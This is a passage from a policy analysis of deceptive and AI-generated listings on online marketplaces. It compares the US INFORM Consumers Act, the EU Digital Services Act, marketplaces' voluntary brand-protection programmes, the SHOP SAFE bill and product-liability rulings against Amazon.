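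A marketplace must give buyers a high-volume seller's name, physical address and a means of contact only if the seller takes in $20,000 or more a year there, which is 500 robes at $40 each. The name may be the one the seller trades under, and the means of contact may be the marketplace's own messaging system. The address could be more revealing, for example if a seller who claims to be a retiring American craftsman has an address in mainland China. But the marketplace may put the information in the order confirmation and the buyer's transaction history instead of on the listing, in which case buyers learn it only after paying.

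Every high-volume seller's listing must also include a way to report suspicious activity electronically and by telephone. The Act does not specify what the marketplace must do with the reports.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the Act together with state attorneys general. FTC guidance for businesses listed the maximum penalty in 2023 as $50,120 per violation. It had risen to $53,088 by September 2025, according to the law firm Wiley's *Amidst Scrutiny of E-Commerce Platforms, FTC Brings First INFORM Consumers Act Case*. State officials can also seek damages on behalf of their residents, but the Act gives buyers no right to sue.

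None of these duties covers the listing itself. The marketplace does not have to check that the pictures match the goods or that the goods exist. It could follow every provision and still display the nonexistent robe, as long as the seller's details were in order.

### The Temu case

For two years nobody enforced the Act in court. On 20 August 2025 its sponsors, Senators Durbin and Cassidy (2025), wrote to the FTC's chair that they had seen no sign of an investigation and that the agency had issued no regulations. Sixteen days later the government sued Whaleco, which runs Temu, in federal court in Massachusetts.

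The FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalty Judgment and Other Relief* (2025) makes two charges, one of which concerns reporting. According to the complaint, Temu gave buyers no way to report suspicious activity by telephone until January 2024. Its "gamified" shopping, where customers spin wheels and play games for coupons while they browse, had no reporting channel at all until November 2024. Even on ordinary listings, buyers using the app often had to scroll down two screens to find a link that read only "Report". To leave a message by telephone, they then had to work through a menu, click another small grey link and wait for an automated call.

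The other charge concerns sellers' identities. Temu left the required names and addresses off its mobile website until at least September 2023 and out of the games until June 2024. Where Temu did disclose them, buyers had to click through vague links such as "See all". The FTC had sent Temu the text of the Act twelve days before it took effect, and the complaint alleges that Temu began to fix the problems only after the agency asked about them.

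The FTC said in its press release that the missing information would help buyers avoid and report stolen, counterfeit or unsafe goods, but the complaint does not allege that any item on Temu was fake, or that Temu failed to collect or verify a seller's details. Temu settled for $2 million, about the maximum penalty for 38 violations. It neither admitted nor denied the allegations, according to McDermott's *FTC settles first INFORM Consumers Act case over online marketplace disclosure violations* (2025). The order requires clear disclosures in every version of the service and a telephone system that lets callers replay and re-record a report before they send it.

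An investigator can find a missing link by opening the app, but needs internal records to judge how well a marketplace checks sellers' identities. Durbin and Cassidy had asked the FTC whether it had ever requested such records, particularly on overseas sellers. The first case therefore did not test the identity checks, which are the central duty in the Act.

No second case under the Act seems to have followed by late 2026. States have instead sued shopping sites under their own consumer laws. Bloomberg Law's *Shein Challenged by Texas Over Product and Data Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that Texas accused Shein in February 2026 of selling toxic products and exposing customers' data. Iowa sued Temu in July, and the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Announces Lawsuit Against Global E-Commerce Marketplace Temu* (2026) lists false claims about the quality of goods among the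 allegations. This allegation is much closer to the harm done by a deceptive listing than anything in the federal case, although it concerns Temu's own claims, not a single seller's.

Durbin also asked 46 companies that run marketplaces how the Act had worked. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin Releases Data On How His INFORM Consumers Act Has Impacted Online Marketplaces* reports that marketplaces have suspended or removed nearly three million seller accounts for selling stolen, counterfeit or unsafe goods since the bill became law. The figure is hard to interpret because eBay alone was suspending hundreds of thousands of sellers a year at the time of the Tiffany case, long before the Act. It also doesn't show how many accounts belonged to people who had been removed before, and a marketplace that kept readmitting the same fraudsters would report a higher number.

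### The European rules

Article 30 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires a marketplace to obtain a trader's details before letting it offer anything to consumers in the EU, whatever the size of the trader's business. The trader must supply its name, address, telephone number and email address, a copy of an identity document or an electronic equivalent, and its payment account details. It must also give its trade register number, if it has one, and certify that it will offer only goods and services that comply with EU law. A trader is anyone who sells in the course of a business, so the rule does not cover people selling their own old clothes.

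The marketplace must make "best efforts" to assess whether the details are reliable and complete. It can consult free official databases or ask the trader for documents from reliable sources. Under the Act's preamble, marketplaces need not carry out excessive or costly fact-finding, and those that have done their best do not guarantee the details to buyers. If a marketplace later has reason to believe that something is wrong with the details, it must ask the trader to correct it and suspend a trader who does not.

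Article 31 also requires marketplaces to make reasonable efforts to check at random whether goods on their sites appear in official databases of illegal products. They do not have to buy or inspect the goods. These checks could catch a heater that a national authority has recorded as a fire hazard, but not a robe that exists only as a picture.

Under Article 32, a marketplace that learns that a trader has sold an illegal product must tell everyone who bought it in the previous six months, name the trader and explain how to seek redress. The American law has no such requirement. Most of the 220 robe buyers would still be waiting for a parcel when the first complaint came in, and a warning would let them dispute the charge at once. They might not get one, however, because the article refers to illegal products. A fleece blanket is legal and only its description was false, so a marketplace could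 argue that it had no duty to warn buyers.

### A new seller with 150 sales

Suppose the robe seller is more careful and closes the shop after 150 orders. At ten orders a day, that takes 15 days, and the first blanket is still six days from arriving. The seller has taken $6,000, which meets the American money test, but is 50 sales short of the sales test.

| | INFORM Consumers Act | Digital Services Act |
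|---|---|---|
| When the marketplace must ask for details | Never, at this volume | Before the first listing |
| What it must collect | Nothing | Name, address, telephone, email, identity document, payment account, any trade register number, a promise to obey EU law |
| What it must check | Nothing | All of these, with "best efforts" |
| What buyers can see | Nothing | Name, address, contact details, any register number and the promise |
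| Check of the AI-made pictures | None | None |

The American marketplace may still know who the seller is. Dick Durbin's office says many companies go beyond the Act and verify sellers below the threshold. But a marketplace that doesn't verify them breaks no rule, and fraudsters are likely to prefer it.

Sellers can also stay below the threshold on purpose. Durbin and Cassidy asked the FTC whether it was considering rules on "structuring", in which an umbrella company spreads its sales over several sellers. Seven shops with 190 sales each could together sell 1,330 robes for $53,200, and none would qualify as high-volume. Creating separate photographs and a plausible owner for each shop used to take some work, but generative AI can do it in an afternoon.

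Under the European rule, the umbrella company would need separate identity details for each of the seven shops, or would have to use the same details seven times. The marketplace could easily spot the repetition by comparing its accounts, though Article 30 does not expressly require it to. A European marketplace that had fully complied would still not know on day 15 that the robe did not exist, though it could tell the buyers and the police who had sold it.

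### Small sellers and home addresses

The American threshold is partly the result of an objection that verification would burden small sellers. eBay's *New INFORM Consumers Act Bill Introduced* (2021) accused large retail chains of an eighteen-month campaign to make it harder for small businesses to sell online. Paperwork that a chain's lawyers can handle easily could deter a part-time seller. eBay backed the bill after changes, and its *Congress Passes INFORM Consumers Act* praised the final version for balancing transparency with sellers' privacy. Both sides had a commercial interest in the rules, since eBay earns fees from small sellers and the chains compete with them.

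Supporters reply that the burden is light. Sellers already have to give the marketplace payment details to get paid, and adding a tax number and a copy of a passport takes minutes. That seems right for most people, but less so for those whose papers don't match or who have no passport. The Digital Services Act helps in some of those cases by giving rejected traders the right to complain.

The two laws also exempt different parties. The American Act exempts small sellers but, according to the FTC's guidance, covers small niche marketplaces. The European one covers small traders but exempts marketplaces with fewer than 50 staff and no more than €10 million in annual turnover, unless they have a very large number of users. The European choice looks better for deceptive listings, because a shop that plans to vanish will nearly always be small. Fraudsters could still move to an exempt marketplace,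 but they would find fewer buyers there.

Privacy is a more serious objection. Many small sellers work from home, and an address on a public page can lead an angry customer or a stalker to their door. The American Act lets a seller who certifies that it has no business address disclose only its country and state. A seller with only a personal phone number can have buyers contact it by email or messaging instead. A marketplace that learns a seller lied to qualify must suspend the seller's sales unless the seller agrees to full disclosure. Article 30 has no comparable exception for traders who work from home.

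A law could also require marketplaces to collect every seller's address but release it only to a court, a regulator, or a buyer with an unresolved claim. That would keep nearly all of the deterrent, since a fraudster fears the police more than the buyer. Partial disclosure under the American rules still shows the seller's country, which is often enough to expose an invented craftsman.

Identity documents for millions of sellers attract thieves, so both laws restrict how marketplaces keep and use the data. These restrictions can make it harder to keep banned sellers out. Under the American Act, a marketplace may not use data collected solely to comply with the Act for anything else unless a law requires it. Comparing a new seller's tax number with those of banned sellers is arguably part of checking that the number is genuine, but the Act does not settle the point. The European rule requires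 marketplaces to delete a trader's details six months after the relationship ends. A banned seller could then return with the same passport, unless the marketplace had other legal grounds for keeping a record. A short list of banned identities, with a right to challenge an entry, would solve this with little burden on honest sellers.

### Forged and borrowed identities

AI can generate pictures of identity documents as well as pictures of products. In February 2024 the news site 404 Media reported that a service called OnlyFake was selling generated pictures of identity documents for $15. Its reporter used one to pass the identity check at a cryptocurrency exchange. If marketplaces only ask for an uploaded picture of an identity document, each new account costs a fraudulent seller about $15 more, compared with a profit of $6,600 per robe listing.

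Supporters answer that a picture of a document is the weakest check and that both laws go further. A marketplace can look up a company number in the official register, match a tax number with a name, or ask the seller to appear on live video, although AI is making faces easier to fake too. The most useful check is probably the bank account. Unlike a forged passport, which only has to look real, the account must work for the seller to receive the money, and a bank has already identified its owner. If a marketplace pays only into an account held in the verified seller's name, a forger has to deceive the bank too. Neither law clearly requires that match, and the American one allows a payee's name instead if the seller has no account.

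A real identity that belongs to somebody else is harder to detect. The American definition of verification covers stolen details, but a person who rents out their passport and bank account will pass every check, including the video call. A new account then costs fraudsters whatever that person charges. The marketplace could at least ban that person, and fraudsters would need somebody new for each shop. Singapore and Taiwan have both tightened identity checks, and their experience offers some evidence of how far fraudsters go to get round them.

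Suing a seller may not help much even when the seller's identity is genuine. If the seller lives abroad, a buyer who has lost $40 will not hire a lawyer there, and many regulators will not pursue such a small sum across a border. A marketplace can act against a foreign seller more easily, by withholding payouts or refusing to open another account.

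## The case for leaving protection to marketplaces' own programmes

Some marketplaces already do more than the American INFORM Consumers Act or the Digital Services Act requires. The INFORM Consumers Act exempts small sellers, but Amazon makes every new seller pass identity checks before selling anything, according to its *Trustworthy Shopping Experience Report* (2026). eBay refunds buyers of most items if the parcel never arrives or doesn't match the listing and the seller won't settle, according to its *2024 Global Transparency Report* (2025). Neither law requires marketplaces to pay such refunds.

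The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank in Washington, argues that competition leads marketplaces to protect buyers. Its president, Daniel Castro (2026), told a House subcommittee in July that marketplaces increasingly compete on buyer protection as well as on price and selection. He added that marketplaces have information and technical skills that government agencies often lack, and asked Congress to set clear expectations but let companies decide how to meet them.

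Part of the argument for that freedom is that it lets marketplaces act quickly. One bill before the subcommittee would require online services to give users seven days' written notice before restricting their accounts. Castro warned that this could delay action against counterfeiters and coordinated scams. At ten orders a day, the robe seller would gain 70 more buyers and $2,800 during the notice period.

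Detection methods also change faster than statutes. A law passed at the time of the Tiffany case that required keyword filters like eBay's would have tied marketplaces to a tool that a misspelling can defeat. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, opposed the SHOP SAFE bill partly because online services already run brand registration schemes and remove confirmed counterfeits automatically. In *U.S. House Reintroduces Bill Enabling Trademark Owners to Target U.S. Companies* (2024), it also predicted that the bill would encourage brand owners to pursue legitimate American businesses instead of counterfeiters.

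### How a brand protection programme works

Amazon's programme starts with proof that a company owns its brand. Brand Registry is free, but an applicant needs a registered trademark or a pending application. The name must match the trademark record exactly, so Amazon would reject "BuywithPrime" if the registered mark were "Buy with Prime". The applicant must also send a photograph of the product or packaging with the name permanently attached, such as by printing or sewing. Amazon refuses stickers, stock images, digitally altered images and computer-generated mockups. It then sends a code to a contact in the public trademark record, and the applicant must get the code from that person, so an impostor would need the real owner's help.

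Members supply their logos, trademarks and product information, which Amazon keeps for reference. In 2019, Amazon was checking more than five billion listing updates a day for suspected counterfeits. In trials with some brands, these checks stopped 100 times as many suspected fakes as Amazon removed after brands reported them. The current software compares text, images and prices together, can recognise a logo that a seller has partly hidden, and can block a listing before any buyer sees it. Amazon also follows social media and other retailers to see which new products are becoming popular. In 2025 it blocked fakes of one viral product eight days before the brand owner had supplied any data, according to Amazon's announcement of its latest report.

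When a fake gets past the software, the brand usually reports it and Amazon decides what to do. Amazon's *Project Zero* lets selected brands remove the listing themselves, but only if it involves a registered trademark or something very similar. To keep this power, a brand must be right at least 99% of the time. Amazon recommends making a test purchase first, and it notifies the seller after a removal. PYMNTS's *Amazon Seized More Than 15 Million Counterfeit Products in 2024* reports that 35,000 brands had used the tool as of Amazon's 2024 figures.

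Amazon's *Transparency* adds a check on the goods. The brand puts a unique barcode on every unit. Amazon records which product each code belongs to and scans the codes when goods arrive at its warehouses. Sellers who ship their own orders must provide the codes when they confirm each order. Nobody can list an enrolled product without valid codes. Buyers can scan most codes with a phone. The brand pays five cents a code for the first million in a year, three cents up to ten million and one cent after that.

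Amazon also takes counterfeiters to court or refers them to the police. Its Counterfeit Crimes Unit has pursued more than 32,000 people and companies in 14 countries since 2020, and courts have sent more than 290 people to prison for an average of 29 months.

eBay relies more on inspection for expensive goods. Under its Authenticity Guarantee, trained specialists examine watches, trainers, handbags, jewellery and trading cards before they reach the buyer. They had handled more than 15 million items by the end of 2025, according to eBay's *Global Transparency Report 2025* (2026). The service covers selected categories in five countries. For other goods, trademark owners can still report fakes through VeRO, the notice programme that eBay relied on against Tiffany.

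### What the official figures show

Both companies publish figures on this work. Amazon's earliest come from its first brand protection report, which covered 2020. The Jordan Times' *Amazon says it blocked 10 billion suspected counterfeit listings* summarised that report.

| Measure | Earlier figure | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon: counterfeit items seized | About 2 million (2020) | More than 15 million (2025) |
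| Amazon: suspected listings blocked | More than 10 billion (2020) | More than 99.9% of suspected infringing listings, with no total |
| Amazon: brands enrolled in Transparency | 88,000 (2024) | More than 90,000 (2026) |
| Amazon: units verified through Transparency since it began | More than 2.5 billion (2024) | More than 2.7 billion (2026) |
| eBay: listings blocked over intellectual property | 45 million (2024) | 56 million (2025) |
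| eBay: rights owners in VeRO | About 72,000 (2024) | About 75,000 (2025) |

These are large programmes, but the figures don't show how many fakes remain. Amazon's 99.9% is the share of suspected infringing listings that it blocked before a brand had to find and report them. If Amazon's software blocked 999,000 listings and brands reported another 1,000, the rate would be 99.9% whether 500 unnoticed fakes remained on the site or 500,000. "Suspected" listings can also include legitimate ones that the software blocked by mistake, and a counterfeiter who tries to post the same listing fifty times may add fifty to the total.

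Counts of blocked listings are also hard to interpret. eBay's *2022 Global Transparency Report* reported 88 million blocked items, nearly twice the 2024 figure, but it counted suspected counterfeits, whereas the later reports count intellectual property violations. Even with identical definitions, a fall could mean that fewer counterfeiters were trying or that more were getting through.

The closest available measure of results is the number of valid infringement notices that brands send. Amazon reported in its 2024 figures that this number had fallen by about 35% since 2020, while the number of products on sale had grown. If fakes had become more common, brands would probably have sent more notices. But some of the fall may be due to Project Zero, which lets brands remove listings without sending Amazon a notice. Notices also leave out fakes that brands haven't found.

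To measure the programme's effect, researchers would need to compare brands that joined with similar brands that had not yet joined, and to buy a random sample of each brand's goods before and after. The published figures contain no such comparison.

### What happened after ITIF's test purchases

Test purchases by outsiders can provide evidence missing from the companies' own figures. In summer 2025, ITIF policy analyst Eli Clemens looked at hundreds of listings on Temu, AliExpress and SHEIN and ordered 51 suspicious products. ITIF's *How Chinese Online Marketplaces Fuel Counterfeits* (2025) reports that 42 arrived and 24 of those were likely counterfeits, including two that the brands had confirmed. After another parcel arrived, the total rose to 25 of 43, with 14 from AliExpress, ten from Temu and one from SHEIN.

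This is not an estimate of how common fakes are, since Clemens deliberately chose listings with signs such as very low prices or reviews that complained of fakes. ITIF also bought nothing from an American marketplace, so the purchases cannot support Castro's claim that American marketplaces protect buyers better. Castro's other evidence was that leading American marketplaces had removed certain hazardous goods after the US product safety regulator warned about them, while several Chinese ones still offered the same or near-identical goods. But this comparison concerns dangerous products rather than counterfeits. ITIF's *Our Supporters* lists Amazon and the South Korean marketplace Coupang among donors of more than $10,000 in the past financial year. The donations don't affect the results of the test purchases, but they are a reason for caution about ITIF's praise of American marketplaces.

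The purchases do show how sellers get round matching. A Temu listing for cold medicine was titled "Cold Relief" and showed a Theraflu box with the manufacturer's name apparently erased. Another seller listed a copy of a branded body oil under "electric massagers". A third sold 542 sets of Philips toothbrush heads before Temu removed them, although one review had called them fake. On AliExpress, a shop selling suspected fake Nike shoes had a "certified brand" label based on the seller's promise that it had the brand's permission.

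Temu removed nearly every product and seller that ITIF had named. AliExpress removed some, more slowly. In ITIF's *Comments to USTR Regarding the 2025 Review of Notorious Markets* (2025), Clemens and a colleague credited Temu for acting quickly but said that later searches had found more over-the-counter medicines there, often in unrelated categories. Temu had earlier told the US Trade Representative that it sold no oral drugs. ITIF did not identify the sellers of the new listings, so they could have been the removed sellers under new names or different sellers. By April 2026, Temu had joined the International AntiCounterfeiting Coalition and said that it screened listings before publication, according to eCommerceNews' *Temu joins anti-counterfeiting coalition to boost IP enforcement* (2026).

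ITIF itself doubts that competition is enough for these companies. Clemens wrote in the Washington Examiner article *US trade representative should shine a spotlight on Chinese counterfeits* that they were unlikely to crack down voluntarily, and Castro told Congress that their incentives to improve were too weak. Temu's American audience grew from 5.1 million visitors in September 2022 to 80.3 million a year later. ITIF's explanation is that Chinese industrial policy rewards marketplaces for growth. A simpler explanation is that many shoppers accept the risk on a $5 purchase or never find out that they bought a fake. In either case, a marketplace can lose little by protecting buyers poorly, which weakens the argument that competition will make it improve.

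### Matching needs a genuine original

Brand protection programmes work by comparing a listing with something real. This makes them much better at finding some deceptive listings than others.

Marketplaces' own programmes are most useful against AI-assisted counterfeits. A chatbot can rewrite the description of a fake handbag in many ways, but the software can still look for the copied logo, shape or name. AI makes it easier to produce altered pictures like the one of the Theraflu box, so matching will miss some listings. The brand can still search for those, buy the product and have the listing removed.

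Whether matching can catch an embellished product depends on whose picture the seller used. One AliExpress seller advertised a Baby Yoda figure with a photograph that licensed sellers also use, and sent ITIF a different toy. Matching could have caught that, but Zhou Ting's dress had no genuine version to match against, only the wrinkled garment in the parcel. Complaints like this don't always involve a brand. Consumer Federation of America's *Holiday Shoppers Beware* (2025) describes complaints by Nebraska, Kentucky and Arkansas that accuse Temu of misrepresenting quality, including through photographs of much better goods than buyers received. Comparison with a brand's own images would also have missed the sellers who sent ITIF authentic products in smaller quantities than the picture showed.

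Phantom products are the hardest case. The heated velvet robe copies no logo or photograph, so the software has nothing to compare it with. Transparency stops sellers from listing an enrolled product without codes, but nobody enrolled the robe. Disney might recognise its gowns in some of the robe ads AFP investigated, and a match could stop the listing, but a seller can avoid this by asking the AI model for a design that doesn't resemble an existing one.

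A brand programme could even help someone who runs a shop under an invented seller's story. Brand Registry checks who owns the name on a cap, not whether the retiring craftsman exists. The shop's owner could register its name as a trademark, sew it into factory-made caps and enrol. Brands that sell on Amazon also get tools for richer product pages, which the owner could use to tell the false story at greater length.

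Some of Amazon's other controls don't need an original. Its software looks for connections between accounts and for suspicious patterns of reviews and sign-ins, and in 2025 it blocked hundreds of millions of suspected fake reviews. Amazon also analyses more than 90 million customer interactions a week, including complaints and reviews. These methods could identify the robe seller's second shop if it shared a bank account or device with the first. They would be less useful against the first shop, which would have no history until customers received the blankets.

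### Extending the tools beyond brands

The simplest extension would be to let makers without a trademark add their products to the reference file. They could submit dated photographs of each design and ask the marketplace to block copies. SHEIN seemed to protect famous brands much better than small designers. Clemens found a T-shirt design from the small American company We the Babes on SHEIN for $14.46, with slightly altered photographs. The original cost $33.50 on the craft marketplace Etsy.

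Amazon already runs the matching software, so adding more pictures should cost it relatively little. Disputes would cost more, because a fraudster could submit stolen photographs before their owner did, and the marketplace would need staff to settle such cases. It could recover the cost through a small fee, refunded to makers whose claims succeed. Amazon's rule against computer-generated mockups would be useful for these files too, although a convincing fake photograph could still get through.

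Unit codes would be cheap to extend to deceptive listings, but less useful there. Amazon's *Transparency FAQ* lists a government-registered trademark and a standard product number as requirements. Without the trademark rule, a small maker could put a code on every $40 robe for five cents each. The code would identify the maker, but a poor robe could also carry a valid code. To confirm that the robe matches its picture, someone would have to inspect a sample before the marketplace issued codes. If an inspection cost $20, it would add two cents to each robe in a batch of 1,000 and $2 to each in a batch of ten. Sellers would presumably pay for it, and the smallest would pay the most per robe.

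Amazon may already have a cheaper way to inspect goods. In its North American warehouses, cameras photograph products on the conveyor belts, and software compares the photographs with catalogue images to find damage such as bent book covers and cracked screens. The same comparison might reveal that a parcel contains a thin blanket instead of a robe, although folded clothing in a plastic bag would be harder to identify than a book. Amazon could check stock as it arrives, before any buyer receives it, and could bear the cost as part of handling the goods. However, a seller with no robes would avoid the check by shipping from elsewhere.

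Test purchases work for every kind of deceptive listing, and both brands and public authorities can make them. The Bavarian Ministry of Economic Affairs (2025) placed 21 orders for 182 items on Temu, SHEIN, AliExpress, Banggood and TikTok Shop, and used the previous year's study to track changes. The ministry focused on product safety and documentation, but an official checking a parcel for a safety label can also see whether it contains the product ordered.

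A random sample would also help answer the question the companies' figures leave open. About 400 purchases would be enough to estimate the share of false listings on one marketplace to within roughly five percentage points. At $40 each, they would cost $16,000 before wages and postage. A marketplace that handled ten million orders a month could cover that by charging less than a fifth of a cent per order for one month. The marketplace could reasonably pay, but someone else should choose the listings and publish the results.

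## The case for a legal duty to screen listings and compensate buyers

A marketplace can withdraw a voluntary programme when it becomes too expensive. Many brand owners and consumer groups therefore want the law to require marketplaces to screen listings, and to compensate buyers when they don't. They argue that marketplaces should have this duty because they profit from sales they could have stopped. A marketplace displays the listing, decides how high it ranks, collects the buyer's money and keeps a share. At a 15% commission, it would earn $1,320 from the robe seller's 220 orders.

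The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Back to School with the SHOP SAFE Act* (2025), the record of an October 2023 hearing, contains the brand owners' version of this argument. Senator Chris Coons argued that if a fake laptop from Best Buy caught fire, Best Buy would be liable to both the customer and the brand owner, whereas under the rule from *Tiffany v. eBay* a marketplace can wait until the brand reports the listing. Steve Lamar, who heads a trade association for clothing and footwear brands, added that brands must monitor every marketplace for fakes but do not have to visit every shop in the country.

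That monitoring is expensive, and the brands pay for all of it. Red Points, a company that searches for fakes on behalf of brands, was reviewing 35 million new listings a day for about 1,200 clients and sending up to 400,000 takedown notices a month, or roughly one for every 2,600 listings. Kari Kammel, who studies counterfeiting at Michigan State University, argued that the judges in *Tiffany* thought it unreasonable to expect a marketplace to look through its own listings, and that machine learning has since made it reasonable.

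### What the SHOP SAFE bill would require

Coons and Senator Thom Tillis reintroduced their SHOP SAFE bill a week before the hearing. Four House members introduced their own version, the *SHOP SAFE Act of 2024* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2024), that June. It would make a marketplace liable when an outside seller uses a counterfeit mark to sell or advertise a product that "implicates health and safety". This means any product that could cause illness or injury in use if its maker ignored safety rules or industry standards. Batteries and car seats clearly qualify, and so does almost anything else in a home. In tests that Lamar's association commissioned, 17 of 47 fake clothes, shoes and accessories contained dangerous levels of substances such as lead and arsenic.

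The marketplace could avoid liability by proving that it had taken reasonable measures to implement each of eight steps before the seller used the mark.

| Step | What the marketplace must do | Does it apply only to counterfeit marks? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Address for lawsuits | Check that the seller has an agent in the United States who can receive court papers or, for an American seller, a verified address | No |
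| 2. Seller's terms | Make the seller accept the jurisdiction of US courts and use images that accurately depict the goods | No |
| 3. Reporting | Give trademark owners and consumers an electronic way to report suspected fakes | Yes |
| 4. Screening | Screen listings before the public sees them, at no charge to trademark owners | Yes |
| 5. Removal | Quickly remove listings that it knows, or should know, involve fakes | Yes |
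| 6. Repeat sellers | Publish a policy of expelling them, typically after three listings in a year | Yes |
| 7. Returning sellers | Screen for expelled sellers who come back under another name | Yes |
| 8. Contact | Give a trademark owner who suspects a seller a verified way to reach it | Yes |

What counts as reasonable would depend on the marketplace's size and resources, the available technology and the information the trademark owner had supplied. But a marketplace that took only seven of the eight steps would have no protection, apparently even if the missing step could not have prevented the sale. For example, a marketplace that had never published a policy on repeat sellers could be liable for the first counterfeit a seller sold.

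The trademark owner could then claim the usual remedies for counterfeiting, including statutory damages of $1,000 to $200,000 for each counterfeit mark and type of goods, and up to $2 million if the infringement was willful. The bill would not compensate the buyer.

The House bill went to the Judiciary Committee and expired with that Congress in January 2025. Nobody seems to have reintroduced it since. Several brand owners' groups now support a narrower bill on counterfeit imports. According to Representative Blake Moore's office (2025), it would let customs officers share data on suspicious shipments with carriers such as UPS and FedEx. Sharing that data might stop some parcels, but the bill would not require anyone to check listings.

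### Objections to the bill

Matt Schruers, president of the technology trade group CCIA, was the main critic at the 2023 hearing. He said that only the trademark owner knows whether it licensed a particular product, so the bill put the duty to act on the party with the least information. Lamar replied that marketplaces can consult the public trademark register. The register shows who owns a name but not what a genuine product looks like. Daniel Shapiro of Red Points said that some brands sell two or three million different products, so their own lawyers can't recognise them all, and that many brands won't give marketplaces detailed product information for fear that it will reach counterfeiters.

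Schruers has the stronger argument here. Amazon's matching software works because brands supply images and product details, but under the House bill a trademark owner need only provide its mark and a contact person. If the mark is already public, the marketplace must screen for it even if the owner has sent nothing. The bill also bars marketplaces from requiring owners to first join a program such as Amazon's Brand Registry.

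Schruers also objected that the Senate bill had dropped an earlier penalty for bogus trademark complaints, so businesses could use false reports to get competitors' listings taken down. The House text has no such penalty either. It would let a blocked seller prove that its goods were genuine, and let the marketplace restore a listing without losing protection. This would help honest sellers recover but do little to discourage false complaints. Supporters at the hearing had no direct answer to this objection, but Congress could easily restore the penalty.

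Opponents also argued that Congress should first see how well the INFORM Consumers Act worked, since it had been in force for less than 100 days. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank affiliated with ITIF, argued that the 2022 law already provided the protections in SHOP SAFE. Kammel answered that her mother had taken counterfeit vitamins for months and felt ill. Under the INFORM Act, her mother would have received the seller's name and address, but the Act doesn't require anyone to stop the sale. The case for waiting has since weakened, because in more than three years the Act has led to one federal lawsuit, which did not test the identity checks.

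Critics also think the bill covers too many services. The digital rights group EFF argued that the bill's language could reach anything from Craigslist to Gmail, and Senator Mazie Hirono worried that its definition of health and safety could include almost any product. The House text applies to any service with $500,000 in annual sales, and to smaller ones 180 days after their tenth qualifying complaint. A marketplace that takes a 15% commission on $500,000 in sales earns $75,000 a year, which might not be enough to pay one person to review listings. Courts could consider the marketplace's size, but only after somebody had sued it.

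The comparison with physical shops is also weaker than Coons suggested. Best Buy chooses its stock, buys it and can open the box. A marketplace that never handles the goods is more like the owner of a flea market. Courts hold flea market owners liable if they know about the fakes or have reason to know. SHOP SAFE would go further and presume a marketplace liable until it proved that it had taken every step the bill requires. The stricter rule may still be justified, but neither landlords nor marketplaces face it now.

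The size of the problem was also in dispute. Kammel's survey found that nearly 66% of American respondents had unintentionally bought a counterfeit, while a summary of the bill from Senator Coons's office cited reports that put the share at about one-quarter. Schruers complained that estimates of the global trade in fakes also included patent infringement and pirated software, which the bill would not affect.

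### What the bill would do about the robe

SHOP SAFE would treat AI-assisted counterfeits like any other counterfeits, and it would probably cover a nonexistent robe if the seller advertised it under a registered clothing brand. But it would not make a marketplace liable for a listing that copies no trademark, even if the product is a heated robe that could burn somebody.

The first two steps might help the robe's buyers indirectly. A marketplace cannot know in advance which sellers will use a counterfeit mark, so to be safe it would have to apply those steps to nearly all of them. The robe seller would then need an agent in the United States and have to accept the jurisdiction of its courts for all claims connected with selling there, including a buyer's claim for deception. One buyer would not sue over $40, but a state attorney general might sue on behalf of all 220.

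The second step would also require the robe seller to use accurate images. This is the only part of the bill that addresses the deception itself, and it is weak. The marketplace must impose the requirement, but the bill does not expressly require it to compare the pictures with the goods. A buyer who received a blanket could not sue the marketplace for leaving the listing up. Most marketplaces' terms already require accurate images, and the robe seller would ignore that rule.

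Congress could create a separate duty, owed to buyers and enforceable by the FTC, to keep listing images accurate. It would then have to decide what a marketplace must do to check them, since no register shows what a seller will ship.

### Who pays when a product injures someone

Courts have more experience making marketplaces pay for injuries. In most American states, a business that sells a defective product is strictly liable, meaning an injured person does not have to prove carelessness. The cases against marketplaces depend on whether the marketplace counts as a seller.

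*Bolger v. Amazon* (2020) concerned a replacement laptop battery that exploded and severely burned Angela Bolger. A Hong Kong company sold the battery, but Amazon had stored it, charged Bolger's card and shipped it in Amazon packaging. A California appeal court held that strict liability could apply because Amazon was a link in the chain between the seller and the customer, could press sellers to improve safety, and might be the only business an injured buyer could reach. In *Loomis v. Amazon* (2021), another California court extended the rule to a hoverboard that the seller, not Amazon, had shipped.

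Other courts have asked who owned the product. In *Erie Insurance v. Amazon* (2019), a headlamp from an Amazon warehouse started a house fire. The Fourth Circuit held that Amazon was not a seller under Maryland law because it had never owned the headlamp. The Texas Supreme Court decided *Amazon v. McMillan* (2021) the same way, after a toddler swallowed a battery from a remote control. In a Pennsylvania case about a dog collar that broke and blinded a woman in one eye, federal judges ruled against Amazon, then withdrew the ruling, and the parties settled.

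The California approach seems better for injury cases. Who owned a product has little bearing on who could have prevented the accident, and a marketplace can arrange its contracts so that it never owns anything. But even *Bolger* would be hard to extend to a deceptive listing. The Fourth Circuit held in *Erie* that Section 230 did not protect Amazon because the claim concerned a defective headlamp, not something a user had published. The robe buyer's complaint is about the seller's pictures, and Section 230 does bar that kind of claim.

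The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) had more success with a federal statute. In July 2024 it decided unanimously that Amazon was a "distributor" of more than 400,000 items that outside sellers sold through Fulfilled by Amazon, its service for storing and delivering their goods. The items were faulty carbon monoxide detectors, hairdryers without protection against electrocution, and children's sleepwear that violated flammability standards. According to Consumer Reports, the commission relied on Amazon's control over pricing, payment, delivery, returns and refunds. Amazon had to propose ways to notify buyers and get the products out of their homes.

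After a second order in January 2025, Amazon sued the Consumer Product Safety Commission, according to Foley & Lardner's *The CPSC and Amazon*. On 24 November 2026 a federal court in Maryland ruled for the agency without a trial. Dow Jones' *Judge Dismisses Amazon Challenge to Consumer Product Safety Commission Orders* (2026) reports Amazon's response that it was committed to removing unsafe or recalled products. An appeal would go to the Fourth Circuit, which decided *Erie*, but this case would concern federal safety law. The ruling covers goods that pass through Amazon's warehouses, not those that sellers ship themselves.

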